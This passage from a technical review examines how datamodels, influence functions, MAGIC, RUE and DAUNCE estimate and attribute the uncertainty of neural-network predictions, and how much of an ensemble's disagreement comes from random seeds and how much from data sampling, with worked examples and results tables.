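With the surrogate, one can also try weightings that would otherwise each need their own set of training runs. For example, if a dataset contains many near-identical frames from the same video, ordinary bootstrap weights can understate the uncertainty because they treat the frames as independent. A statistician might prefer to give all the frames in a video the same random weight, which only requires summing the datamodel's coefficients within each video before drawing the weights. One could also vary only the weights of the truck pictures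 to see how much of the spread comes from that class. These estimates would be no more accurate than the datamodel, but they could suggest which weightings to check with real training.

The most distinctive use is to trace the spread back to particular training examples. V is a sum with one term per example, so example i's share is (θᵢ − θ̄)²/V. In the earlier case with four training examples, the weights were 1.0, 0.5, −0.5 and 0.2, with a mean of 0.3.

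| Training example | Weight | Squared deviation from the mean | Share of V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.49 | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 3% |
| 3 | −0.5 | 0.64 | 54% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 1% |

Example 3 contributes the most, although example 1 has the largest weight, because example 3 is further from the mean. In a real datamodel most weights should be close to zero, so large positive and large negative weights would both contribute a lot. Squaring also concentrates the shares in the examples furthest from the mean. If the mean is zero, one training image with a weight of 0.2 contributes as much as 400 images with weights of 0.01.

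Dropout networks and small ensembles cannot provide such a breakdown, and the full pool of retrained networks provides it only through a regression like the one that produces the datamodel. The first version of Jain and Bates's paper, *Frequentist Validity of Epistemic Uncertainty Estimators*, names "uncertainty attribution", the search for the data points responsible for a model's uncertainty, as a direction for future work. Both versions call the datamodel experiment a proof of concept. The first says it could lead to a way to approximate the bootstrap measure, and the revision says it could lead to a more nuanced understanding of where uncertainty comes from.

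The second goal suits a datamodel better, but the shares only measure how sensitive the average prediction is to the sampling of each example. They don't account for disagreement that comes from seeds, and a large share doesn't mean that the example is mislabelled or that collecting more like it would help. To test the shares, one could reweight only the examples with the largest ones, retrain, and see whether the average margin varies as much as the datamodel predicts.

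## Ensemble experiments separating training randomness from data sampling

A datamodel predicts the average output over training runs, so even a perfect one would leave out the disagreement that comes from random seeds. Researchers can measure how much of an ensemble's disagreement comes from seeds and how much from data by training several networks on each of several versions of the training set.

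### Splitting the variance

Let f(D, s) be the output on the target after training on dataset D with seed s. Write F(D) for its average over seeds and F̄ for the average of F(D) over datasets. Then

f(D, s) − F̄ = [f(D, s) − F(D)] + [F(D) − F̄]

Squaring both sides and averaging gives

Var(f) = average over D of Var_s(f(D, s)) + Var_D(F(D))

The cross term vanishes because, for any fixed dataset, the first bracket averages to zero and the second is constant. The first term of the result is the seed component and the second is the data component. A datamodel predicts F(D), so the spread of its predictions can match only the data component, which was 23% of the total for a typical image in the CIFAR-10 retraining tests. A linear datamodel also misses any part of the data component that comes from interactions.

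The table shows a small example with two datasets and two seeds. The outputs are probabilities of class A.

| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average | Variance between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| Dataset 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.04 |

The four probabilities have a variance of 0.05. The seed component is 0.04, and the averages of 0.7 and 0.5 give a data component of 0.01.

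### Splitting mutual information

Jain and Bates split the bootstrap's MI in the same way, by adding and subtracting the entropy of each dataset's averaged prediction:

- data component = H(average over all networks) − average over D of H(average over seeds)
- seed component = average over D of [H(average over seeds) − average over seeds of H(single network)]

The seed component is the MI of an ensemble trained on one reweighted dataset, averaged over many such datasets. The MI of a deep ensemble is the same quantity for the original dataset.

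In the example, the overall average is 0.6, with an entropy of 0.971 bits. The two dataset averages have entropies of 0.881 and 1 bit, with a mean of 0.941, so the data component is 0.971 − 0.941 = 0.030 bits. The MI between seeds is 0.147 bits for the first dataset and 0.119 for the second, so the seed component is their average, 0.133 bits. The data component is therefore 0.23 times the seed component, close to the variance ratio of 0.25.

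A datamodel that perfectly predicted each class's average probability would recover the data component exactly. A datamodel fitted to margins would not, because the sigmoid of an average margin differs from the average probability. For example, consider two classes where half of the seeds give a margin 2 above the average and half give one 2 below it, and the average varies slightly between datasets. By the small-variance approximation, the MI computed from the average margins is about six times the true data component when the average margin is near 0, and about a third of it when the average margin is near 4. The data component is therefore an upper limit on the variance of a perfect datamodel's predicted margins, but not on the MI computed from them.

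### Measurements on four datasets

To measure the components, Jain and Bates trained a deep ensemble of B networks on the full dataset. They then drew B sets of Dirichlet weights and trained B networks on each reweighted dataset. With B = 10, this takes 110 networks. For ImageNet, limited compute restricted them to B = 4, or 20 networks.

The four tasks differ in dataset size and training method. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, Jain and Bates trained a ResNet-18 from random parameters. For ISIC, a set of 900 skin-lesion photographs labelled benign or malignant, they trained a small new network to classify features from a pretrained ResNet-50. For AG News, a set of 120,000 news articles in four categories, they fine-tuned TinyBERT, a small pretrained language model.

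| Dataset | Data component ÷ seed component | Rank correlation, deep ensemble and seed component | Deep ensemble's MI ÷ seed component |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| ISIC | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| AG News | 0.42 | 0.96 | 0.88 |

The seed component is larger than the data component on every dataset. Taken at face value, the ratios in the first column mean that the data component makes up 17% to 35% of the bootstrap's MI. The datamodel's MI estimates leave out the seed component, which is a plausible reason why they were lower than dropout's.

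Each ratio is the slope of a best-fit line through the origin, with one point per test example. The slope depends mostly on the examples with the largest MI, so the ratio for a typical example could differ.

Small ensembles also make the data component look too large. Each dataset's average comes from only B seeds, so the averages would differ by chance even if the data had no effect. If the variance between seeds is σ², this chance variation is σ²/B, and the calculation counts it as an effect of the data. Jain and Bates use plain averages in place of the expectations. With plain averages, and when MI is roughly proportional to variance, the estimated ratio is too high by about 1/B. Subtracting that amount gives a rough correction:

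| Dataset | Reported ratio | 1/B | Corrected ratio | Data component's share of MI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 10% |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 20% |
| ISIC | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 31% |
| AG News | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 24% |

The comparison between the deep ensemble and the seed component doesn't need this correction, because a small B lowers both by the same factor. But the high rank correlations between them may partly reflect how confident the average prediction is, as in the comparison of datamodels with dropout.

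The CIFAR-10 result may not carry over to better networks. Jain and Bates trained theirs for only 15 passes through the data and reached 83% accuracy, while the ResNet-9 networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained on all the data reached 93%. Averaging over ten seeds raised accuracy from 83% to 89%, so many of the mistakes varied from one seed to another. Longer training might remove some of that variation.

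Data sampling can contribute more than the seed. For BERT on QNLI, the noise-to-signal ratio of 0.19 implies that the data component is about five times the seed component, although that ratio comes from random subsets and is not based on MI.

### The component that the theorem covers

Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles work well because they capture most of an asymptotically correct estimate of the Bayesian MI. This conclusion relies on their theorem linking the bootstrap's MI to the Bayesian MI.

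The theorem assumes that there is a single best parameter setting and that every training run nearly reaches it. Under these assumptions, all seeds lead to nearly the same predictions, so the seed component is negligible compared with the data component, and a deep ensemble would miss nearly all of the Bayesian MI. In these experiments, seeds cause most of the disagreement, so the assumptions do not hold and the theorem doesn't show that the total is correct.

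The theorem therefore supports using the data component, which is the one a datamodel can estimate, to approximate the Bayesian MI. It does not support using disagreement between seeds this way, although that disagreement may still help identify unreliable predictions.

### New datasets instead of reweighted ones

Reweighting only imitates collecting new data. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, instead used separate datasets for two regression problems. They trained networks with several seeds on each dataset and used the variance of all the predictions as the reference for ensemble methods.

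Their synthetic problem has one input variable. The true curve oscillates rapidly on the left, where the data has little noise, and is smooth on the right, where the noise is large. Since they knew the process that generated the data, they could draw 20 new datasets and train ten networks on each. For a real problem, they split 1.2 million New York taxi trips into 100 separate parts of about 12,000 trips each and trained five networks on each part to predict trip duration.

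| Average variance of predictions | Reference | Deep ensemble | Bootstrapped ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 100 examples | 0.041 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Synthetic, 500 examples | 0.013 | 0.004 | 0.003 |
| Taxi trips | 0.0129 | 0.0083 | 0.0082 |

The reference variance for taxi trips splits into 0.0096 from seeds and 0.0033 from data, a data-to-seed ratio of 0.34. Some of the data component may again be due to chance, because each part had only five seeds. The deep ensemble's variance is fairly close to the seed component, as in the classification experiments.

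Bootstrapped ensembles vary both the data and the seeds, so their variance should be higher than a deep ensemble's, but it was no higher in any of these cases. The synthetic estimates varied a lot between runs, so the small differences between the two ensembles mean little, but both were far below the reference. Jiménez and colleagues point out that a bootstrap can only reuse examples in the dataset and is only approximate for finite samples. A datamodel that perfectly imitated the bootstrap would have the same problem.

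The synthetic results are more encouraging for ranking because the seed component, though larger for almost all inputs, was strongly correlated with the data component. If this also held for image classifiers, a datamodel could rank images correctly by total variance while missing most of it. Jain and Bates report the ratio of the two components but not their correlation.

In the synthetic problem, both components shrank as the dataset grew. This complicates Jain and Bates's suggestion that training a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than collecting more data. A bigger ensemble averages out more of the randomness between seeds, but it can't reduce the data component, whereas more data can reduce both.

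Neither component includes errors that all the networks share. On the left side of the synthetic problem, the networks in a deep ensemble all made similar, poor predictions of the true curve, so their variance was low despite the error. A surrogate for the ensemble's spread would also miss this error.

### Does varying the data improve an ensemble?

In *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020) tested a common explanation for the weak performance of bootstrapped networks, which is that each network learns from only about 63% of the distinct training examples. Even after they adjusted for the number of distinct examples, bootstrapped ensembles were no better than simpler baselines.

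This is consistent with a small data component but doesn't measure its size. A bootstrapped ensemble could capture more of the uncertainty from limited data and still score no better on a benchmark, particularly if its individual networks are less accurate.

nnU-Net, a widely used program for medical image segmentation (outlining organs or lesions), trains five networks by default, each on a different 80% of the data. Many researchers use the disagreement among these networks as a measure of uncertainty. In *Lost in the Folds*, Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues (2026) looked at ten studies that claimed to use deep ensembles and found that seven had actually used networks trained on different parts of the data.

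The comparison used three datasets in which several experts had outlined each image. The deep ensembles were better calibrated on all three, with an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 17–18 percentage points, compared with 19–20 for the networks trained on different parts of the data. On two of the datasets, however, the uncertainty maps from the networks trained on different parts matched the experts' disagreements slightly better.

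The comparison does not isolate the effect of varying the data, because each network in the deep ensemble also had 25% more training data. A cleaner test would compare five seeds on one 80% subset with five seeds on five different 80% subsets.

### Disagreement that disappears in larger models

The size of the seed component depends on what counts as one model. If each ensemble member is the average of K networks trained with different seeds, averaging divides the variance between members by K, so MI also falls by a factor of about K when the variance is small. This drop in MI reflects no new information about the target, because the training data is the same.

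*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) calls this "epistemic uncertainty collapse". In a toy regression problem with ten such members, the disagreement vanished as K grew. Disagreement also fell as simple networks trained on MNIST became wider (more units per layer). The paper suggests that a wide network may act like an average of many smaller networks inside it. Splitting large image classifiers into sub-models recovered some of the hidden disagreement, which makes this explanation plausible but doesn't rule out other reasons why wide networks agree more.

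The collapse conflicts with the requirement in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty* that epistemic uncertainty must fall as the dataset grows and rise as the model becomes more expressive. If the second part is right, disagreement between seeds is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty for large models, and a surrogate that reproduced it perfectly would be an equally poor measure.

Averaging over seeds does not shrink the data component, because all K networks in a member share the same data. Datamodels are therefore more relevant to someone who uses an averaged prediction. With the corrected CIFAR-10 ratio of 0.11, the data component is about 10% of the MI for single networks. If each member averages ten networks, the ratio rises to about 1.1, and the data component is roughly half of the remaining MI. Testing whether the data component also falls in wider networks would require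 training them on different datasets.

### Attributing the spread to training examples

One response to the missing seed component is to predict the spread between seeds as well as the average. Mlodozeniec and colleagues developed a framework for this, distributional training data attribution, which aims to predict how the distribution of outputs over training runs depends on the dataset. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) says the framework treats training randomness as part of what attribution should explain, rather than as a nuisance.

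The influence of a training example is the difference between the output distributions with and without it. Different ways of measuring that difference give different kinds of influence. Besides the changes in mean and variance described earlier, Mlodozeniec and colleagues use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. It can detect a change in the distribution's shape even if the mean and variance stay the same.

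Their basic method avoids retraining without each example:

1. Train several networks on the full dataset with different seeds.
2. For each network, calculate how its final parameters would respond to a slightly lower weight on the chosen example. This requires following the effect through every training step, a technique called unrolled differentiation.
3. Extrapolate that response to a weight of zero, and compute the network's new output on the target.
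4. Compare the distribution of new outputs with the distribution of original ones.

Removing a training example can change the variance across networks because each network may respond differently. Suppose three networks have outputs of 1, 2 and 3, and removing an example would shift them by +0.5, 0 and −0.5. The new outputs are 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The mean is still 2, but the variance falls from 0.67 to 0.17.

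Mlodozeniec and colleagues tested the method on a dataset for predicting the strength of concrete. They removed a fixed subset of the training data and compared the predicted outputs with those of networks retrained without that subset. The predicted distribution was closer to the retrained one than the original was, both in its mean and in Wasserstein distance. Together with their small regression problem and the MNIST experiment described earlier, this shows that the method can work on small networks. All three tests removed data from the full training set, so they do not establish that the method works for bootstrap weights, which reweight every example at once.

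They also propose extending the linear datamodeling score to other kinds of influence. A variance version would check whether a method correctly ranks training subsets by how much the outputs of models trained on them vary between seeds. In their preliminary results, the ranking of the training data depended on which kind of influence was measured, so a method that does well on the ordinary score may still do poorly on the variance version.

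### A second datamodel for the variance between seeds

Mlodozeniec and colleagues calculate influence from gradients and do not fit a linear datamodel to the variance. The following procedure for doing so is a proposal, not something they tested:

1. Draw m random subsets and train R networks on each, with R at least 2 and a different seed for every network.
2. Average the R margins for each subset and fit the usual datamodel, g(w), to the averages.
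3. For each subset j, compute the sample variance sⱼ² = Σᵣ (yⱼᵣ − ȳⱼ)²/(R − 1), where yⱼᵣ is the margin of network r and ȳⱼ is the subset's average.
4. Fit a second datamodel, h(w) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢwᵢ, to the sample variances.

With two networks per subset, sⱼ² is half the squared difference between their margins, so margins of 3 and 1 give sⱼ² = 2. The average margin cancels out of the difference, which avoids subtracting one large prediction from another, as separate datamodels for the margin and its square would require. A negative φᵢ means that including example i tends to bring the margins from different seeds closer together.

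To estimate the total MI for a two-class problem, one could draw a random weighting w, then draw a margin from a normal distribution with mean g(w) and variance h(w). Repeating this many times, converting the margins to probabilities and applying the MI formula would give an estimate that includes both components. A linear h(w) could give a negative variance for some weightings, so fitting the logarithm of the expected variance as a weighted sum may be better.

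The main difficulty is that sⱼ² is noisy. If the margins are roughly normal, a variance estimated from two networks has a standard deviation of about 1.4 times the true variance. If the true variance between seeds differs between subsets by about 10%, even a perfect h(w) would explain only about 0.5% of the variation in sⱼ².

With 300,000 CIFAR-10 networks arranged as 150,000 pairs, estimating a separate weight for each of the 50,000 training images would add an error of about σ⁴, by the approximation used earlier for least squares. That is 100 times the signal of 0.01σ⁴. A lasso would help only if a few images had large effects on the variance. Dividing the images into 100 groups and fitting one weight per group would reduce the added error to about 0.0013σ⁴, or an eighth of the signal. The proposal therefore looks feasible for groups of training images, provided that the groups capture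 most of the signal.

A first step that needs less compute would be to check whether the variance between seeds depends on the subset at all. Vary and colleagues trained 40 CIFAR-10 networks on each of 300 subsets, enough for this check. For normal margins, chance alone would make the 300 estimated variances differ by about 23%. A larger spread, found consistently across many test images, would suggest that a second datamodel has something to predict.

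The average of the sⱼ² values already gives the size of the seed component for random subsets, so estimating it doesn't require a second datamodel. The second datamodel could instead show which training data raises or lowers the variance across seeds. For instance, if it predicted that removing one group of truck images would double the variance on a particular test image, one could train 20 networks without that group and 20 on all the data, then compare the variance of their outputs on that image.

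## Gradient-based surrogates for uncertainty

Fitting a linear datamodel takes hundreds of thousands of training runs because each run yields a single noisy output. Differentiation can supply all n coefficients from one run. Suppose that a weight wᵢ multiplies the loss of training example i, and that all the weights start at 1. The derivative of the output with respect to each weight gives n slopes, which define a surrogate:

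g(w) = f(1) + Σ sᵢ(wᵢ − 1)

Here f(1) is the output after training on the full dataset, and sᵢ is the slope for example i. This is a linear datamodel with sᵢ in place of θᵢ. Statisticians call the slopes the influence function.

### The influence-function formula

Suppose that training exactly minimises the weighted loss Σ wᵢℓᵢ, where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. At the minimum, the weighted gradients cancel out, so Σ wᵢ∇ℓᵢ = 0. Raising wᵢ slightly upsets this balance, and the parameters move until they restore it. The resulting slope is

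sᵢ = −∇f · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

where ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ turns the pull of example i into a movement of the parameters, and ∇f turns that movement into a change in the output. Park and colleagues credit the formula to work by Cook and Weisberg from 1982.

Suppose a one-parameter model predicts the single number that minimises the squared error on the data 1, 2 and 6. The trained value is the mean, 3, and the slopes are −2/3, −1/3 and 1. If the third point is removed, the surrogate predicts 3 − 1 = 2, but the mean of the other two is 1.5. However, the sum of the squared slopes is 14/9, which is exactly the variance of the mean under an ordinary bootstrap. This match holds because multinomial counts always sum to n, which makes the mean a weighted sum of the counts.

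The three slopes add up to zero. This always happens when training minimises the loss exactly and without a penalty, because scaling all the weights by the same factor doesn't change the trained model. The zero sum rules out adding a constant to every slope, and it means the surrogate's predictions don't depend on what the random weights sum to.

### A local slope and a half-size average

A datamodel fitted at α = 0.5 averages an example's effect over many half-size training sets, whereas the slope describes its effect only near the full set. Under exact minimisation, an example's slope should be about half the difference between its datamodel weight and the mean datamodel weight. The sum of squared slopes therefore avoids the fourfold overestimate that datamodel weights fitted on half-size sets give at a total weight of n.

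At the full dataset, the gradient-based surrogate assigns near-duplicate images slopes close to zero, while a datamodel fitted to small subsets assigns each copy some influence.

Unlike a datamodel fitted to weights of zero and one, a slope gives direct evidence about fractional weights. But it only covers small changes in the weights, and bootstrap sampling changes them substantially. The variance of the weights, after scaling them to a mean of 1, measures how far a weighting is from the full dataset. It is about 0.01 when 1% of the examples are missing, 0.25 when 20% are missing, and about 1 for a bootstrap sample or a random half of the dataset.

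### From TRAK to differentiating the whole training run

The classical formula assumes a single well-defined minimum, and neural networks don't have one. For a large network, H is also too big to compute or invert. Park and colleagues designed TRAK to avoid these problems in five steps:

1. Approximate the trained network's output as a linear function of its parameters, so that training resembles logistic regression on the gradients.
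2. Compress each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix.
3. Apply a known formula for the effect of leaving one example out of a logistic regression.
4. Average the results over several networks trained on random subsets, to smooth out differences between seeds.
5. Shrink the scores and set small ones to zero.

TRAK reached accuracy comparable to datamodels with over 100 times less computation. It models the output log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of the true class. This output is more convenient than the correct-class margin because its sigmoid is exactly p, even with ten classes. An MI computed from it would still merge the nine wrong classes into one and require the true label.

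TRAK's scores are less suitable for estimating variance because their scale can be wrong. *MAGIC* (2025) compared predictions with the losses of retrained models. The predictions from TRAK and from influence functions with an approximate Hessian had the wrong order of magnitude and had to be rescaled to fit on the same plot. Variance scales with the square of the slopes, so slopes that are ten times too small make the variance a hundred times too small.

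MAGIC computes the slopes exactly for the actual training run. Training is a chain of updates, each of which depends on the current parameters and on the weights of the examples in that batch. The algorithm starts from the final output and goes back through the chain, working out how each batch's weights affected the output through that update and how the output depended on the parameters before it. Adding up the weights' contributions across all updates gives every sᵢ. Mlodozeniec and colleagues show that the classical formula is a limit of this kind of calculation, even when the training loss has no single minimum.

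The tests removed a random 1% of the training data, retrained with the same seed, and scored the predictions with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). MAGIC scored 0.96 for a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for existing methods. It scored 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions, where existing methods did no better than chance.

Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library released in June 2026, replicated the experiment on the language model GPT-2, fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They used 50 target texts and 400 retrained models:

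| Method | What it differentiates | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | The run, approximated by a few segments | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The final model, with an approximate Hessian | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

The replication had to use its own batch size and its own value for one sensitive optimiser setting, so the high score doesn't depend on copying the original setup exactly.

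These results cover small changes to the data. The largest removals tested were 20% of the examples, which is a quarter of the way to a bootstrap by the variance measure above. MAGIC's LDS falls as more examples are removed. The paper attributes this decline to curvature in the output as a function of the weights, which makes the tangent less accurate for larger changes.

The method also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the slopes only slightly. Without smoothness, the slopes could be large and erratic, and so could a variance computed from their squares. Many standard training procedures are not smooth and need to be modified. One workaround is to train for a few hundred steps and treat the result as the starting point, but the surrogate then leaves out the influence of the data used in those steps.

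### What fixing the seed does to the uncertainty

With the seed fixed, training randomness no longer lowers the LDS, which partly explains why MAGIC's scores are so high. But fixing the seed does not isolate the data component of an ensemble's disagreement. Suppose two seeds give probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 on one dataset, and 0.5 and 0.9 on another. The average over seeds is 0.7 for both datasets, so the data component is zero. But with either seed held fixed, changing the dataset moves the probability by 0.4, a variance of 0.04. The spread at a fixed seed includes effects of the data that are specific to that seed, and leaves out the part of the seed's effect that is the same for every dataset.

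Computing a separate surrogate for each of several training seeds would capture the variation due to the seed. One could then repeatedly pick a seed at random, draw a bootstrap weighting of the training data, and evaluate that seed's surrogate at that weighting. If the surrogates were accurate for bootstrap weights, the spread of the results would include variation from both the data and the seed.

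Computation limits this plan, because MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training one network, for each target and each seed. With five seeds, one target takes the equivalent of 15 to 25 training runs. Training 100 bootstrapped networks takes 100 runs and covers every target, so retraining takes less computation when there are more than about four to seven targets. MAGIC does take less computation than a datamodel. Covering all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with one seed would take the equivalent of 30,000 to 50,000 training runs, while the datamodel's 300,000 networks, each trained on half the data, took the equivalent of about 150,000.

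### Resampling Uncertainty Estimation

Six years before MAGIC, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Can You Trust This Prediction?*, had already put an influence-function surrogate under bootstrap weights. They wanted to check the predictions of a model that someone else had trained, without changing how it was trained. Their algorithm, Resampling Uncertainty Estimation (RUE), has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each training example, and the Hessian H at the trained parameters.
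2. Add a constant λ to the diagonal of H, a correction called damping, so that it has an inverse.
3. Draw multinomial bootstrap counts w and move the parameters to θ − H⁻¹Σ(wᵢ − 1)∇ℓᵢ.
4. Run the model with the new parameters, repeat from step 3, and report the variance of the predictions.

Only the movement of the parameters is linear here, since RUE runs the real network at each new setting. For small movements, the variance is approximately

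Σ rᵢ² [∇f(x) · H⁻¹∇f(xᵢ)]²

where rᵢ is the model's error on training example i. This is the sum of squared slopes, the same quantity as V for a datamodel. The term in brackets measures how similar the target x is to training example xᵢ from the network's point of view. Uncertainty is therefore high where the model made large errors on similar training examples, or where the data barely constrains the relevant parameters.

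The formula fails for a regression network that fits its training data perfectly, because every rᵢ is zero and so the estimated variance is zero for every target. Real bootstrap refits would still differ, because each leaves out some examples. Damping also lowers the estimate. Schulam and Saria chose λ so that the smallest curvature was at least 1. This makes the parameters move a hundredth as far in a direction where the curvature had been 0.01, even though most of the uncertainty should be in such poorly constrained directions.

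They tested RUE on eight regression datasets, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. At most levels of error on most datasets, RUE's variance identified inaccurate predictions better than three other methods that also work on an already trained model. But on the power-plant dataset, no method scored above 0.56, and guessing would score 0.5.

They also turned each variance into a predictive distribution by adding the noise variance estimated from the training errors. The table gives the average negative log-likelihood (lower is better). "One gradient step" is a cruder version of RUE that ignores the Hessian.

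| Dataset | Dropout | Deep ensemble | RUE | One gradient step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Housing | 2.46 | 2.39 | 2.54 | 2.55 |
| Concrete | 3.04 | 3.05 | 3.36 | 3.40 |
| Energy | 1.99 | 1.40 | 2.27 | 2.32 |
| Robot arm | −0.95 | −1.19 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Naval | −3.80 | −4.17 | −3.33 | −3.01 |
| Power plant | 2.80 | 2.78 | 2.88 | 2.90 |
| Wine | 0.93 | 0.93 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Yacht | 1.55 | 1.18 | 3.02 | 2.99 |

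Schulam and Saria call RUE competitive on housing, power plant and wine, but it scores worse than dropout and deep ensembles on all eight datasets. The comparison is not entirely fair to RUE, because the dropout and ensemble scores come from an earlier paper, and Schulam and Saria used only about 600 training examples for the larger datasets. The table's last two columns are nearly the same for most datasets, which suggests that the network's fit and the shared noise variance determine most of the likelihood. If so, the table is weak evidence about the quality of RUE's variance. None of these tests compares RUE's variance with the variance of networks retrained on the same bootstrap samples.

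*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Learning* (2021) treats a very wide network as a kernel regression, a simpler model whose fit has an exact formula, and computes the influence function of the prediction instead of the parameters.

### The MNIST experiment

Jain and Bates applied much the same method to classification. They trained one LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, on 6,000 MNIST digits, 600 per class. They computed influence functions only for the last two fully connected layers and kept the earlier layers fixed. They then drew 100 sets of multinomial weights, used the influence functions to shift the parameters for each set, and applied the MI formula to the resulting class probabilities. For comparison, they trained a network with a dropout rate of 0.5.

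The two MI estimates were correlated, but those from influence functions were about ten times smaller. Jain and Bates suggest this is because influence functions start from a single trained network and so miss the variation between seeds.

Their explanation is plausible and can be roughly checked against their measurements on other datasets, where the bootstrap's full MI was about three to ten times its data component, depending on the dataset and on the correction for small ensembles. Losing the seed component could therefore account for a factor of ten only if MNIST is at the top of that range. The difference could also have other causes. Fixing the earlier layers removes any uncertainty about the features they compute, and dropout's estimate depends on the dropout rate. There is also a numerical problem with well-fitted digits. Their gradients and their contribution to the Hessian both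 approach zero, and the formula divides one by the other, so even a small amount of damping can affect the answer.

Retraining could distinguish between these explanations. LeNet-5 is small, so one could train it on the same 100 weightings with the seed fixed, then again with different seeds. If the fixed-seed networks matched the influence functions and the varied-seed networks had ten times the MI, Jain and Bates would be right.

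Their experiment with CIFAR-10 datamodels differs in almost every respect:

| | Influence functions | Datamodels |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset and network | MNIST, LeNet-5 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 |
| Networks behind the surrogate | 1 | At least 300,000 |
| Where the surrogate is centred | Full dataset | Random subsets |
| Random weights | 100 multinomial | 100 Dirichlet |
| Classes in the MI | 10 | 2 |
| Needs the true label | No | Yes |
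| Compared with dropout | Correlated, about 10 times lower | High rank correlation, consistently lower |

Both surrogates leave out the average effect of the seed. The sizes of their estimates don't show which one captures more of the uncertainty, because a datamodel's spread also depends on the total of the random weights and on noise in its coefficients. The influence-function version is more practical because it produces a full set of class probabilities from one ordinary network, without a label, so it works on new inputs.

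### When the approximation matched retraining

*Bayesian Conformal Prediction via the Bayesian Bootstrap* (Gibson, 2025) compares an influence-function bootstrap with real retraining. Conformal methods use held-out data to adjust prediction intervals until they contain the true value at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Gibson draws Dirichlet weights with a concentration parameter, a. Setting a = 1 gives the usual Bayesian bootstrap, and a larger value keeps the weights closer to uniform, because their variance is about 1/a when they are scaled to a mean of 1. Gibson picks the a that gives the best predictions on held-out data.

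The approximation's error grows with the square of the parameter change, so it should be accurate when the weights are nearly uniform and the loss is close to quadratic. On a neural-network regression with one input, the surrogate and full retraining gave almost identical means and 90% intervals. Gibson concludes that the approximation is excellent when *a* is about 1 or more and the sample size is moderate.

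This is the most direct evidence that such a surrogate can imitate a bootstrap, but it comes from one small problem, and both sets of intervals include observation noise, which can hide errors in the epistemic part. If the noise variance is 1, and reweighting adds 0.04 under retraining but only 0.01 under the surrogate, the surrogate's epistemic variance is too small by a factor of four. The interval widths would still differ by only about 1.5%, which would not be visible on the plot.

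Tuning *a* can also hide a missing seed component. For a linear surrogate, changing *a* multiplies the variance of every prediction by nearly the same factor, so tuning can make the intervals wide enough on average but cannot correct the surrogate's ranking of targets by variance.

The wider results are mixed. On ten synthetic functions, the 90% intervals from the influence-function method and from a Bayesian neural network both covered 86% of the test values on average. (Gibson's text gives the Bayesian network's coverage as around 55%, which contradicts the results table.) The influence-function method had the better average log score, but the Bayesian network scored better on seven of the ten functions. On MNIST, the method's uncertainty correlated with its errors at 0.387, compared with 0.295 for dropout. On California house prices, its 95% intervals covered only 89.1% of the test values,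 compared with 94.7% for dropout. The method also took eight to nine times as long as dropout on both datasets.

### Attribution from the covariance of perturbed models

The studies so far start with attribution scores and derive a spread from them. Pan, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DAUNCE*, go the other way. They create a spread of models and read the attribution scores off it:

1. Start from a trained model and make K copies.
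2. Continue training each copy on a random subset of the data, with a small random perturbation to the loss of each example.
3. Record the loss of every training example and every target under each of the K models.
4. Score a training example by the covariance, across the K models, between its loss and the target's loss.

If the losses on a training image and a target tend to rise and fall together, the same directions in parameter space affect both. Pan and colleagues show that, for small perturbations, the expected covariance of the two losses is proportional to ∇ℓᵢ · H⁻¹∇ℓⱼ, which is the influence-function formula with the target's loss as the output. In a matrix of these covariances, the off-diagonal entries are therefore attribution scores, and the diagonal entries are the variances of the losses, which measure uncertainty.

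The scale of these variances is arbitrary because it depends on how strongly the models were perturbed. The proof assumes perturbations with a variance of 1, but the algorithm's uniform perturbations have a variance of 1/3. This difference multiplies every score by the same factor, so it doesn't change their order.

On CIFAR-10, the method had an LDS of 0.124 with covariances and 0.130 with correlations, which give less weight to outliers with large gradients. It scored higher than TRAK and about the same as influence functions that use an approximate Hessian. Adding models raised the LDS at first, but the fitted curve levels off at 0.16 and reaches half of that with about eight models. Because the method needs no gradients from the model, Pan and colleagues could apply it to OpenAI's GPT models through the public fine-tuning service, where it retrieved training examples they had planted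 to trigger a refusal.

All K models are derived from the same trained network, so their spread leaves out most of the variation between networks trained with independent seeds. Pan and colleagues tested the attribution scores but not the variances, and it is still unknown whether the diagonal of the table ranks targets by uncertainty as well as an ensemble does.

### Attribution as lost information

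Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, published in April, make uncertainty the thing to attribute. They score a group of training examples S by how much the entropy of the prediction would rise without it:

information loss = H(f | data without S) − H(f | all data)

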